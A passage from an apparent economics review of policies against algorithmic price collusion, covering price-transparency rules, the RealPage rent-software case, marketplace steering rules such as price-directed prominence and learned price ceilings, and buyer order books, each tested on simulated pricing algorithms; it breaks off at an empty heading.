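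In 2012 Chile's government began requiring petrol stations to report their prices to a public website. The economist Fernando Luco found that margins rose there too, by roughly a tenth on average and by less where drivers searched more. A tenth of the margin is much less than a tenth of the pump price, so the effect on prices was far smaller than in Denmark.

Since 2015, Israel has required large supermarket chains to post the price of every item in every shop online. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that the rule lowered prices by about 4 to 5%. Journalists used the data to compare chains, and cheaper chains cited the comparisons in their advertising.

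Germany's fuel-price database had a less consistent effect. Breiderhoff and Dewenter report that earlier studies found slight price increases after its introduction in 2013, but more recent evidence shows small decreases. In France, a similar policy had no significant effect.

Who learns something new from the data could explain these differences. Danish concrete producers learned about discounts that had been secret. Israeli supermarkets could already check rivals' shelves, so shoppers and journalists probably gained more from the data than the chains did. Petrol stations display their prices on large signs, but a database lets both drivers and rival stations compare them at once. None of these studies tests the effect of hiding prices that were already public, and sellers that have learned to coordinate might keep doing so after the data disappear.

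### The cost to buyers

The main drawback of hiding prices from rivals is that buyers need the same information. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, describe economists as divided because information helps buyers make good choices but can also support collusion.

If one shop charges 10 and another 8, a buyer who can compare them pays 8, while one who picks a shop at random pays 9 on average. Sellers also have less reason to cut prices if few buyers notice, so prices can be higher even without collusion.

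As the first section noted, collusion may also become easier to sustain. Suppose each seller in that section's example sells one unit at a margin of 10. A seller that undercuts sells two units at a margin of 7.50, so it earns 15. If only half of the extra customers learn of its lower price, it sells 1.5 units and earns 11.25. Its gain from undercutting falls from 5 to 1.25, and the lowest δ that sustains collusion drops from 0.56 to 0.24, if rivals still notice the undercut and punish it as severely. Hiding prices from everyone therefore helps only if it weakens rivals' monitoring more than it weakens buyers' response.

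### Showing buyers only the lowest prices

One proposed compromise is to show consumers only the cheapest offers. Breiderhoff and Dewenter explain that Austria's official fuel-price website lists the ten stations nearest to a driver but shows prices only for the five cheapest. The sixth-cheapest station loses most of the drivers who rely on the site, but can win them back with a small price cut.

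Suppose a station would sell 100 litres an hour if the site listed it, including 40 litres to people who use the site. At a margin of 10 cents a litre, it earns €10 an hour when listed and €6 when not. If cutting its price by half a cent gets it onto the list, its hourly earnings rise from €6 to €9.50. When the site shows every price, the same cut might attract hardly anyone.

In *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie*, a statement for a Bundestag hearing in March, Haucap (2026) recommended adding this feature to the German noon rule and drafted a clause that would let the economy ministry limit price apps to showing consumers only the lowest fuel prices. Haucap cites a 2024 study of the German petrol market by Simon Martin as evidence that the mechanism strengthens competition between stations. Breiderhoff and Dewenter, also citing Martin, add that showing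 fewer prices makes it harder for stations to coordinate.

Rivals can still see and punish a price cut, because a station that undercuts them will appear on the list. But they can no longer see whether the more expensive stations have followed a price increase. The rule therefore probably works mainly by increasing the reward for being cheap and making it riskier to lead a price increase.

The restriction also works only if drivers and stations have no other source that shows more prices. In Austria, private websites and apps now publish more prices than the official site does. This would be less of a problem in Germany, where the apps get their data from a single official database, but stations could still read each other's signs or share data through a pricing-software supplier. Drivers lose little from the restriction, since few of them are looking for an expensive station. However, one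 on their route may be worth a slightly higher price.

### RealPage and shared pricing software

The leading case on confidential data is against RealPage, an American company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to reduce competition between them. According to the complaint, the software drew on its clients' leases, and RealPage also made more than 50,000 calls a month to landlords to ask about rents, discounts and vacancies.

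Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its software on confidential data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the software could not use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent. RealPage would also have to stop its telephone surveys and change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

These terms would leave advertised rents available but remove information about discounts. If a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but offers the first month free, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month over a year. Without confidential data, a rival's software has only the $2,000 figure and may not detect the undercut. The limit on training data does less to prevent monitoring, because a year's delay is short compared with the 5.9 years in the earlier example. However, old data are of little use for judging current demand.

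Information about demand may matter as much as the monitoring of rivals' prices. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model software that has more information about demand than the firms using it and controls what they see. Firms are most tempted to undercut when demand is high, because there is more business to win. Software designed to maximise their joint profit therefore hides how high demand is.

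Suppose two landlords have no costs, tenants rent 8 − *p* flats when demand is low and 12 − *p* when it is high, and both are equally likely. With δ at about 0.55, landlords who know the level of demand can charge 4 when it is low, but only about 2.54 when it is high, because any higher price would make undercutting worthwhile. If they get no information about demand from the software, they expect average demand and can sustain a price of 5 all the time, so tenants pay more at both levels of demand.

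In this example, denying data to landlords would not lower rents, because the software's advantage comes from withholding information from them. With more patient landlords, however, a ban on data can help tenants even if the landlords continue to collude. If δ is 0.95, informed landlords charge the monopoly price, which is 4 when demand is low and 6 when it is high, while uninformed ones always charge 5. The average price is the same, but tenants are better off with the constant price because they rent more flats when demand is high. Their average surplus, the difference between what the flats are worth to them and what they pay, rises from 13 to 14.5.

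The model simplifies the RealPage case considerably. It assumes that every landlord uses the software, whereas RealPage's clients account for only about a tenth of American rental housing, though more than two thirds of apartment buildings in some areas. RealPage withholds data on individual competitors from its clients, but one landlord attributed this to the risk of collusion, not to a wish to prevent undercutting. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim provide more direct empirical evidence. They estimate that the rents clients charge fit a model of joint profit maximisation better than one of independent pricing.

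Two states have gone further than the settlement in some respects. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms. RealPage challenged it in federal court, arguing that it restricts lawful speech, including advice based on public data. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to all industries. It bans shared pricing algorithms when they are part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others to adopt the prices such algorithms recommend.

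Neither law prevents the kind of collusion in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where each firm runs its own algorithm and learns from prices that everyone can see. No published study appears to have measured either law's effect on prices. Any effect on rents would appear slowly because many leases last a year, and researchers would have to separate it from the effects of changes in housing supply.

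## Online marketplaces that steer buyers to price cutters

An online marketplace decides which offers shoppers see first, and most shoppers consider only those. It can make undercutting more profitable by steering shoppers towards price cutters, much as Austria's fuel-price website does by showing prices only for the cheapest stations. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied two steering rules as a remedy for algorithmic collusion.

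Amazon's buy box already works somewhat like this. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon features one of them, based mainly on price but also on past performance. Shoppers can click through to the others, but the featured seller may get 80% or more of the sales, according to an early draft of the study by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020).

### Showing only the cheapest sellers

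Under price-directed prominence, the simpler of the two rules, the marketplace shows buyers a fixed number of sellers in each period, choosing those with the lowest prices. It breaks ties at random and ignores past prices.

When sellers do not collude, the rule drives prices down to cost, because a hidden seller sells nothing and so undercuts the displayed ones as long as any profit is left. Buyers lose some choice but still gain overall if the marketplace shows more than about 37% of the sellers. With ten sellers, showing fewer than four harms buyers.

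Patient sellers can still collude under this rule. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs 2 to supply, buyers take two units per period at any price up to 12, and the marketplace shows one seller at a time. If both charge 12, each appears half the time and earns 10 per period on average. A seller that charges 11.99 makes every sale that period and earns almost 20, but if both then charge 2 forever, neither earns anything more. Collusion holds if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or δ ≥ 1/2, where δ is the weight sellers put on next period's profit relative to this period's.

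The rule increases the gain from undercutting, but it also makes punishment harsher. Sellers of different products normally earn some profit even in a price war, but under this rule they earn none. In Calvano and colleagues' market, showing buyers only one of the two sellers raises the lowest discount factor δ that sustains full collusion only from about 0.40 to 0.50. With *n* sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, so at a δ of 0.95 the rule prevents full collusion only if more than 20 sellers compete for the one position.

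The rule harms buyers if sellers still collude fully. In the same market, two colluding sellers would lower their price from 1.93 to 1.80, but buyers' surplus would fall by about 11% because those who prefer the hidden product could no longer buy it.

### Keeping a price cutter on display

Dynamic price-directed prominence also takes past prices into account. The marketplace starts by showing only the cheapest seller. It keeps showing that seller in later periods as long as the seller does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount. If either condition fails, the marketplace again shows whichever seller is cheapest.

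Suppose the cushion in the example is 8. One seller asks 11.99, earns almost 20 and wins the position. Expecting retaliation, it lowers its price to 8 in the next period. To take the position, its rival would have to undercut that price by more than 8, which would mean paying people to take the product. The price cutter keeps the position and earns 12 in every later period, compared with 10 under collusion. Because retaliation can't push its profit below the collusive level, collusion fails at any δ.

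A smaller cushion gives less protection:

| Cushion | Profit per period the price cutter can secure | Lowest δ for full collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 7 or 8 | 10 or 12 | none |

With *n* sellers, the cushion is large enough if a seller charging a price equal to it would earn at least 1/*n* of the monopoly profit. Each seller could then get more than an equal share by undercutting first, so no division of the monopoly profit would satisfy them all. The same argument rules out collusion at lower prices. In the working paper version of the study, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) prove that with such a cushion the price equals cost in every period, however patient the sellers are.

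The ban on price increases is essential because without it, the displayed seller could win the position with a low price and then use the cushion to charge more. The marketplace can apply both conditions without knowing anyone's costs, but it needs some idea of costs and demand to choose the cushion. Buyers could also protect a price cutter by committing to stay with it, as the next section discusses.

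### Q-learning sellers under the two rules

The working paper tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a market almost identical to Calvano and colleagues', except that prices could range from the sellers' cost, 1, to 2.1. The researchers varied the share of steered buyers from none to all and let the rest see both sellers. They set the cushion at 0.3 and compared products that buyers consider quite different with products they consider close substitutes.

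| | Distinct products | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash price without steering | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Fully collusive price without steering | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Algorithms' price without steering | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Simple rule for all buyers | about 1.56; buyers' surplus down 7% | about 1.60; surplus up 35% |
| Dynamic rule at its most effective share of buyers | about 1.38; surplus up 25% | about 1.48; surplus up 75% |

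When products were distinct, the simple rule left buyers worse off, as theory predicts for a cartel, because prices fell too little to make up for the lost choice. The dynamic rule pushed the price below the one-shot Nash price of a market without steering.

With close substitutes, the price under the dynamic rule remained far above the Nash level, possibly because the cushion was too small. These algorithms could not price below cost, so a cushion of 0.3 fully protected a seller charging 1.30. For distinct products, a seller at that price earns 0.283 per period, slightly more than the 0.276 it would earn as its half of the monopoly profit. For close substitutes, theory requires a cushion of slightly more than 0.4.

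The dynamic rule's results in the table are the best among 100 possible shares of buyers, so they flatter it. With distinct products, buyers gained at only 38% of those shares. The way the algorithms learned also mattered. Johnson and colleagues steered 70% of buyers and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The table below gives the percentage of combinations in which buyers gained:

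| Market | Simple rule | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, distinct products | 13% | 68% |
| Two sellers, close substitutes | 83% | 80% |
| Three sellers, distinct products | 0% | 98% |

The results also depended on patience (δ). For distinct products, the simple rule helped buyers only when δ was about 0.90 or lower, while the dynamic rule could help at every δ tested except 0.99.

Some results contradict the theory. The dynamic rule suddenly became much less effective when the marketplace steered every buyer. A hidden seller then earns nothing over a wide range of prices, so it finds no reason through trial and error to prefer a lower one. A larger cushion should do no harm in theory, but it widens this range, and buyers' gains shrank once the cushion passed a certain size.

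The algorithms also did not know which seller held the protected position. When the researchers gave them this information, buyers' greatest gain for distinct products rose from 25% to 50%, and the sudden drop disappeared. They conclude that a marketplace might benefit from explaining its rule to the people who design pricing software. By contrast, Gur, Macnamara and colleagues (2019) design promotion policies that prevent a seller from learning how much a prominent position is worth.

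According to the published article, the dynamic rule lowers prices because it disrupts the algorithms' ability to split the profit by taking turns making sales. This fits the incentive condition, since a seller that expects to keep the position has no reason to give its rival a turn.

### A marketplace that learns its own rule

Researchers can also let software search for a display rule. Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, treated the marketplace as a leader that commits to a rule and the sellers as followers that adapt to it. Their training procedure repeats these steps:

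1. The marketplace's algorithm chooses a display rule.
2. Two Q-learning sellers start afresh and adapt to the rule for 50,000 periods.
3. The sellers stop learning, and the algorithm scores the rule by buyers' surplus over the next 30 periods.
4. The algorithm adjusts the rule in light of the score.

Training lasted 50 million periods, or about 1,000 rounds. The delay in scoring matters because a rule that works well at first may lead the sellers to charge more later as they learn. When the algorithm instead received a score in every period, while the sellers were still learning, its rules did no better than dynamic price-directed prominence.

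All the rules set a price ceiling and display every seller at or below it. A seller above the ceiling sells nothing, so the threat of punishment can no longer sustain a price that high, although a price cutter can still be punished. Both products stay on display if both sellers comply.

Brero and colleagues prove that a ceiling just above cost gives buyers nearly the highest possible surplus. In the simulations, the learned ceilings came close to this result. Both sellers ended up charging the lowest available price above cost, about 1.24, and buyers' surplus was about 0.94, compared with roughly 0.72 at the one-shot Nash price.

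A fixed ceiling is risky if costs change. If the cost rises from 1 to 1.38 and the ceiling stays at 1.24, sellers must either lose money or not be shown to buyers. Brero and colleagues also trained rules whose ceiling depends on sellers' current prices. During scoring, they replaced the sellers' prices with random ones 40% of the time to teach the algorithm to handle unexpected prices. The resulting rules worked reasonably well at costs of 1.38 and 1.67 and still limited collusion at a cost of 1. Fixed ceilings failed even with this training. In an earlier version of the paper, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) report that buyers' surplus fell to zero under fixed ceilings.

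Training also succeeded when the marketplace could not see the sellers' Q-tables, when sellers restarted their learning at different times, and when the score used only the posted prices and the number of sellers on display, which a real marketplace would have.

The sellers were easy opponents, however. Each could choose among only five prices, so its table had 125 cells instead of 3,375. After 50,000 periods, they still chose prices at random about 60% of the time, and the researchers turned off these random choices for scoring to save computing time. A rule that controls these sellers might not control sellers that have had time to learn to collude.

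A newer test, in the October 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022), uses 15 prices and hides the sellers' costs from the marketplace. Both sellers have a cost of either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability. The test compares learned rules with the best fixed ceiling, 1.55, and with a simple hand-made rule. The hand-made rule sets the ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below about 1.31 or above 1.55.

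| Display rule | Buyers' surplus at cost 1 | At cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Hand-made rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 training runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

On average, the learned rules gave buyers 8.4% more surplus than the fixed ceiling. They gave buyers less than the hand-made rule did because five of the 25 training runs went badly, though the median run was slightly better than the hand-made rule. A marketplace could test its learned rules and discard the bad ones, but their small advantage over the hand-made rule would hardly justify the extra complexity.

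The hand-made rule works without any threat against price cutters. At a cost of 1, both sellers do best to charge 1.31. A seller that charges more is no longer shown to buyers, while one that cuts its price to 1.24 sells more but earns 0.133 instead of 0.152. At a cost of 1.5, the same reasoning leads both to charge 1.55. The lower limit on the ceiling keeps both products available, because sellers don't have to undercut each other down to cost to stay visible.

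Q-learning sellers did not always find this equilibrium. At the lower cost, they settled at 1.31 in 20 of 25 sessions under the hand-made rule and at higher prices in the other five. Under one of the best learned rules, they settled at 1.31 in all 25. That rule differed from the hand-made one only in how it treated unequal prices, which the sellers encounter while exploring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether this advantage would persist with other kinds of pricing algorithm.

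### People and language models competing for a buy box

Most sellers on marketplaces use simpler tools than Q-learning. They fill in a form with rules such as "if I lose the buy box, match the lowest price". In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants designed such rules for a laboratory market. Two sellers with no costs set whole-number prices from 2 to 10 and took turns changing them over 50 periods. The cheaper seller won the buy box and made the only sale, and a random draw decided ties. Participants could not change their rules once a match started.

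Any price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium in this market. Suppose both sellers start at 10, keep their price when they win the buy box and match the other's price when they lose it. Each then earns 5 per period on average. A seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 9 until the other matches it, usually one period later, and then averages 4.50. It gains 4 once and loses 0.50 in each remaining period, so an early cut reduces its total earnings. The buy box also makes monitoring easier, because a seller that loses it learns that a rival may have undercut it.

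The researchers then added features found in commercial pricing tools, including warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these raised prices, mainly because participants set higher starting prices and chose less aggressive rules. Prices were highest when the form offered a ready-made rule that copied the rival's price. Advice from the language model did not raise them further.

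Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models design the rules on their own. Models that reason before answering charged substantially more than people did, and many chose to copy their rival's price. Models without this ability more often chose to undercut and ended up with low prices.

The experiment shows that giving every sale to the cheapest seller is not enough to prevent high prices, as theory predicts for the simple rule. It had no version without a buy box, so it does not measure how much the buy box lowers prices. No published experiment appears to test the dynamic rule on language models, which might understand a protected position better than Q-learning sellers do because the marketplace could describe it to them in words.

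### Less choice and unequal treatment

The dynamic rule shows steered buyers only one seller, so people who prefer another product lose out. Johnson and colleagues argue that the fall in price can be worth more to buyers than the lost choice. Under the demand their simulations assume for distinct products, buyers are better off with a single product sold at cost than with full collusion among any realistic number of sellers. That calculation assumes the price falls to cost, which did not happen in the simulations.

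The *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) also considers showing several protected sellers. This weakens the rule because a price cutter shares the display with rivals that can punish it. With the same demand, the proof that prices still fall to cost when two sellers are shown requires nearly 6,000 sellers competing for the two positions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule might work with fewer sellers, but the proof offers little reassurance for ordinary markets. Price ceilings avoid this difficulty because they can leave every complying seller on display.

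Protecting the displayed seller also puts equally good rivals at a disadvantage. Suppose the displayed seller charges 1.30 and the cushion is 0.30. A rival that charges 1.10 stays hidden from steered buyers, who pay 0.20 more than they need to. Once the displayed seller's price has fallen to its cost of 1, a newcomer has to charge less than 0.70 to take over. A newcomer with a cost of 0.80 is more efficient than the current seller but can't profitably replace it.

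Johnson and colleagues accept this unequal treatment in order to break collusion, and note that the cushion at least lets a much more efficient newcomer in. They reject a simpler rule that would give all future sales to whichever seller was cheapest at the start, because it would shut out newcomers completely. In the supplement, they let the marketplace suspend the protection at random and hold an open contest for the position. The newcomer in the example could then win by charging just under 1. Prices can still fall to cost, but if sellers are very patient, the marketplace may need long periods of protection between contests, so the newcomer might wait a long time.

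Another objection is that if price alone determines who appears, sellers have a reason to offer cheap, poor products. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present their exact rules as ideal. A marketplace could also consider ratings and delivery times, as Amazon does with past performance, but sellers would then find it harder to tell whether a price cut would win them the position.

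### Whether the marketplace wants lower prices

Marketplaces usually charge sellers a fee per sale, a percentage of revenue, or both. A marketplace that charges per sale earns more when sales rise, so it often benefits from lower prices, while one that takes a percentage of revenue can benefit from higher prices.

Suppose buyers purchase 20 − *p* units at price *p* and the marketplace keeps 15% of revenue. If sellers' costs, including the effect of the commission, are 2 per unit, a cartel charges 11 and the marketplace earns 14.85. If steering lowered the price to 2, the marketplace would earn 5.40. If costs are 12 instead, the cartel charges 16 and the marketplace earns 9.60, but it would earn 14.40 if steering lowered the price to 12. A marketplace for downloads, which cost almost nothing to supply, therefore has less reason to fight collusion than one for electronics with high wholesale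 costs.

In their supplement, Johnson and colleagues derive the same pattern for their own model of demand. They also show that under full collusion the simple rule always reduces commission revenue, since both prices and sales fall.

In the simulations, neither rule raised revenue per shopper. Johnson and colleagues reply that lower prices may bring more shoppers to the site, who then buy other things as well. They calculated how many more shoppers the marketplace would need to break even for each 1% increase in buyers' surplus, with 70% of buyers steered:

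| Rule and market | To keep revenue constant | To keep units sold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, two sellers, close substitutes | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| Dynamic rule, two sellers, close substitutes | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| Dynamic rule, two sellers, distinct products | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic rule, three sellers, distinct products | 1.71% | none |

In the first row, buyers' surplus rose by about 20%, and to break even a marketplace that takes a percentage of revenue would need about 6% more shoppers, while one that charges per sale would need 0.6% more. With distinct products and a percentage commission, the number of shoppers would have to grow about twice as fast as their surplus. The working paper has no data on how shoppers respond, so it does not show that steering would pay for itself.

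The marketplace can also change its fees. In the supplement's model, it sets a new fee to suit the steering rule and keeps some of the benefit. Buyers still gain if the fee is a fixed amount per sale and the conditions under which steering helps them are met. If the fee is a percentage, the proof for the simple rule in a competitive market requires the marketplace to put at least as much weight on buyers' surplus as on its own revenue.

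A marketplace could also use these methods to keep prices up. Brero and colleagues trained their algorithm to maximise buyers' surplus, but a company could train it to maximise commissions instead. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that marketplaces such as Amazon also supply pricing tools to sellers, and that a marketplace paid by commission has a direct incentive to keep prices higher. Independent suppliers of pricing tools have a similar incentive, because sellers that avoid price wars are more likely to keep paying for the software.

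A regulator could require marketplaces to steer buyers towards price cutters, but Johnson and colleagues do not recommend such a duty. It would be hard to enforce, because outsiders would have to distinguish a rule that protects price cutters from one that favours particular sellers for other reasons. A regulator could more easily check whether a marketplace follows a published rule with a stated cushion, especially with access to its records of prices and displayed offers.

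## Order books that protect price cutters, and penalties on punishing

Buyers can protect a price cutter without a marketplace's help if enough of them promise to keep buying from it. In May 2026, Banerjee proposed a way to organise such promises, so that a seller keeps some of its sales during the price war that follows its undercut. In September, Sivachandran and Paleja proposed penalising algorithms that retaliate. Both proposals respond directly to algorithmic collusion.

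### Committing demand to a price cutter

In Banerjee's scheme, an order book is a collection of purchases that buyers have promised to make. Its operator could be the marketplace or an independent company that negotiates for buyers and keeps a small margin. The scheme has four steps:

1. The operator invites buyers to commit some of their future purchases at a price well below recent prices.
2. It combines these commitments into a block of demand that lasts for several periods.
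3. It offers the block to the sellers.
4. A seller that agrees to supply at that price gets the block. If several agree, the one with the lowest price gets it.

The remaining purchases stay in the ordinary market, where rivals can still start a price war. In each period of that war, the seller with the block earns

(1 − λ) × π + λ × (q − c),

where λ is the block's share of total demand, π is what the seller would earn in the price war without the block, q is the contract price and c is the cost of one unit. The formula treats total demand as one unit per period.

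Banerjee gives an example from petrol retailing. Stations have recently charged 1.80, and a seller must go at least 0.24 lower to qualify for the contract, so the contract price is 1.56. Buyers commit half of total demand for five periods. Petrol costs the stations 1, and a station that undercuts would normally earn 0.20 per period in the price war. With the committed demand, it earns 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.56, or 0.38. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, the extra 0.18 per period is worth 0.77 over the five periods, which reduces the loss meant to deter undercutting.

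The effect on collusion depends on how long the price war lasts. In the first section's example, each seller earns 10 under collusion, 15 when it undercuts and 6 in a price war. If serving every buyer at the contract price would earn 15, a seller with half of the demand in its block earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 15, or 10.5, during the price war, more than under collusion. A five-period price war therefore can't deter undercutting at any δ. A permanent price war still can, because the seller earns only 6 once the block expires. But the lowest δ that sustains collusion rises from 0.56 to about 0.82.

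Very patient sellers could therefore outlast the order book. But the price wars in Calvano and colleagues' experiment usually ended within five to seven periods, so a five-period block would cover most of the punishment that the Q-learning algorithms learned.

### The test with deep-learning sellers

Banerjee tested the scheme on pairs of the neural-network sellers described in the first section, in a market with Calvano and colleagues' demand and costs. Each network chose among six moves, from four price steps below the rival's last price to three steps above it. These networks generally follow a rival's price increases. Table-based Q-learning algorithms often respond by cutting their prices instead, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm.

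Banerjee trained 100 pairs without the order book and 100 with it, for a million periods each, then turned off random exploration and recorded the prices buyers paid. The block contained half of total demand and lasted five periods. To win it, a seller had to set a price at least three price steps (about 0.24) below the average price over the previous ten periods.

| Sellers' costs | One-shot Nash price | Average price without the order book | With it | Collusion gap closed |
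|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.0 | 1.4729 | 1.6461 | 1.5647 | 47.0% |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.5656 | 1.6920 | 1.6469 | 35.6% |

With equal costs, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in price runs from 0.061 to 0.101, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The price was still 6% above the one-shot Nash level. Unequal costs are an important test because a marketplace that steers buyers by comparing prices may reward a seller for having low costs rather than for leaving a collusive arrangement.

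After training, the sellers rarely used the order book. Only 10 of the 100 pairs ever had a block in force, so the discounted contracts cannot account for most of the fall in average price. The sellers had learned to charge less in the ordinary market.

To find out why, Banerjee started trained pairs at high prices and forced one seller to cut its price by three steps for a single period. The rival's price stayed fixed in that period, and both networks then set their own prices again. Each condition included 800 such cuts.

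| Average effect on the undercutter's profit | Without the order book | With it |
|---|---|---|
| In the period of the cut | +0.042 | +0.153 |
| In later periods, discounted | −0.288 | +0.414 |
| Total | −0.246 | +0.567 |

The order book turned undercutting from a loss into a gain, mostly because later profits rose instead of falling. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, because every forced cut won the block. The networks' unforced choices are stronger evidence. When both prices had been high and steady, their preferred move was a cut in 47% of cases after training with the order book, compared with 18% after training without it. Starting from the same high prices, pairs trained with the order book also eventually charged about 0.13 less than pairs trained without it.

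### How much demand buyers must commit

The results depend heavily on how much demand buyers commit and for how long. The table gives average prices for 20 combinations, compared with 1.646 without an order book:

| Share of demand committed | 1 period | 3 periods | 5 periods | 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.666 | 1.677 | 1.671 | 1.658 |
| 20% | 1.676 | 1.669 | 1.674 | 1.653 |
| 30% | 1.672 | 1.636 | 1.641 | 1.645 |
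| 40% | 1.661 | 1.571 | 1.618 | 1.593 |
| 50% | 1.656 | 1.569 | 1.565 | 1.570 |

When buyers committed 10% or 20% of demand, prices were slightly higher than without the scheme, but none of these increases is statistically significant after Banerjee corrects for the number of combinations tested. Prices fell clearly only when buyers committed at least 40% of demand for several periods. The main result comes from the best of the 20 combinations, but neighboring combinations did almost as well.

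As the column for one period shows, a one-period block did not lower prices at any share. Such a block gives the seller extra sales when it undercuts but no protection afterwards, so the result suggests that protection from the price war matters more than the immediate reward.

A share of 40% or 50% is a lot to ask of buyers, and the simulation doesn't model their decision. It assigns half of all demand to the first seller that qualifies. The sellers could also cut their price by exactly three steps in one move, which is the cut needed to qualify from a steady price, and this made the reward easier to discover. On the other hand, the networks received no information about the order book and had to learn about it from their profits alone, whereas real sellers would know the rules.

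The size of the required discount also matters, but Banerjee's comparison varies only the share and the duration. At the average price of 1.646, a seller has to charge about 1.41 to qualify, which is below the one-shot Nash price. A smaller discount would be easier to offer, but it would also let sellers win the block with a price still well above the competitive level.

Banerjee prefers the order book to the dynamic steering rule partly because a seller may not have the capacity to serve most of the market. But the order book has the same problem if a block contains half of all demand. If both sellers charge the one-shot Nash price in the ordinary market, the seller with the block makes about three quarters of all sales while the contract lasts.

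### Risks for buyers and sellers

A buyer gains from committing if the contract price is no higher than the average price it expects to pay otherwise, with later periods discounted. Banerjee points out that this limits the harm the scheme can do, since buyers who expect competitive prices will not accept a contract at a higher price.

The same condition creates a problem when buyers expect the scheme to work. The contract protects the seller by holding buyers to a fixed price while a price war makes petrol cheaper elsewhere. Suppose a driver commits to pay 1.56 when stations charge 1.80. The driver saves 0.24 per unit if prices stay there, but overpays by 0.16 if a price war pushes them down to 1.40. Committing is worthwhile only if the chance of such a price war is below 60%, yet the contract takes effect just after a seller has undercut its rivals, when a price war is most likely.

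Drivers who stay out get the low prices without the risk, so each would prefer that others commit. If too few do, the block is too small to work. A deeper discount reduces the risk, since a contract at 1.41 would still be cheap if a price war stopped at the one-shot Nash price. The operator would also need a way to hold drivers to their commitments once prices fell.

Buyers also don't know in advance which seller will supply them. Banerjee's model assumes that committing changes only what they pay. This assumption is reasonable for petrol or a generic medicine, the two markets Banerjee suggests, provided the winning petrol station isn't far out of the driver's way. It is less reasonable when products differ, because some buyers will receive a product they like less.

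The seller's main risk is a rise in costs. A station that has promised petrol at 1.56 loses 0.04 on every unit if its cost rises from 1 to 1.60. Banerjee proposes linking the contract price to a public index of input costs, such as the wholesale price of petrol. Sellers would then compete on the markup they add to the index. If the winning markup were 0.56 and the index rose to 1.60, committed buyers would pay 2.16, so the risk would pass to them.

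*Index Contracts and Spot Market Competition* shows that contracts make collusion easier if their price closely follows the price in the ordinary market, because a seller that undercuts its rivals there would also earn less on all its existing contracts. Tying the contract price to an index of wholesale costs avoids this problem as long as the colluding sellers cannot influence the index.

Fixed-price contracts can help sellers collude when every seller has some. Liski and Montero, in *Forward Trading and Collusion in Oligopoly*, find that selling in advance can sustain collusive profits that would otherwise be impossible. A seller has less to gain from undercutting if its rivals' customers have already signed contracts. If the contracts last long enough, they also soften the price war that would punish undercutting. *The length of contracts and collusion* (2009) finds that collusion becomes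 harder to sustain as contracts get longer.

The first section's example illustrates both effects. Suppose each seller has already sold half its output at the collusive price, so undercutting gains it 2.5 instead of 5. If the contracts expire before the price war starts, the seller still loses 4 in every later period, and the lowest δ that sustains collusion falls from 0.56 to 0.38. If the contracts last forever, the seller loses only 2 per period, and the lowest δ returns to 0.56.

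Unlike these arrangements, the order book gives a contract only to a seller that cuts its price. An operator that gave every seller a block could end up helping them collude.

### An earlier version that paid punished sellers

Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed that a marketplace compensate punished sellers directly. If one seller cuts its price and others later cut theirs, the marketplace tops up the first seller's revenue to what it earned in the period when it undercut them. In the first section's example, if the seller had no costs, the marketplace would pay it 9 per period to raise its income from 6 to 15. Banerjee proves that, among a broad class of collusive plans, the only remaining equilibrium is for sellers to charge the one-shot Nash price in every period. There are then no price wars, so the marketplace never has to pay.

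In a test with Q-learning sellers, the average price fell from 1.6886 to 1.5860, cutting the markup over the one-shot Nash price by about 47%. The marketplace paid nothing in any of the final test runs. Banerjee excluded 20 of the 128 simulations from these averages because they failed to settle or ended in price cycles.

The version for Q-learning sellers restores profit instead of revenue, so the marketplace needs an estimate of the sellers' costs. When the estimate was 10% too low or 25% too high, the markup fell by only 26 to 28%. The marketplace also has to commit in advance to paying, since it has no reason to pay once the undercut has happened.

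Sellers might abuse the rule by staging a price war and sharing the payments. Banerjee replies that no court would enforce such an agreement. But tacit collusion doesn't depend on enforceable agreements, and sellers could share the payments by taking turns cutting prices first. The order book avoids this problem because the money comes from buyers who have agreed to a price.

### Simple penal codes

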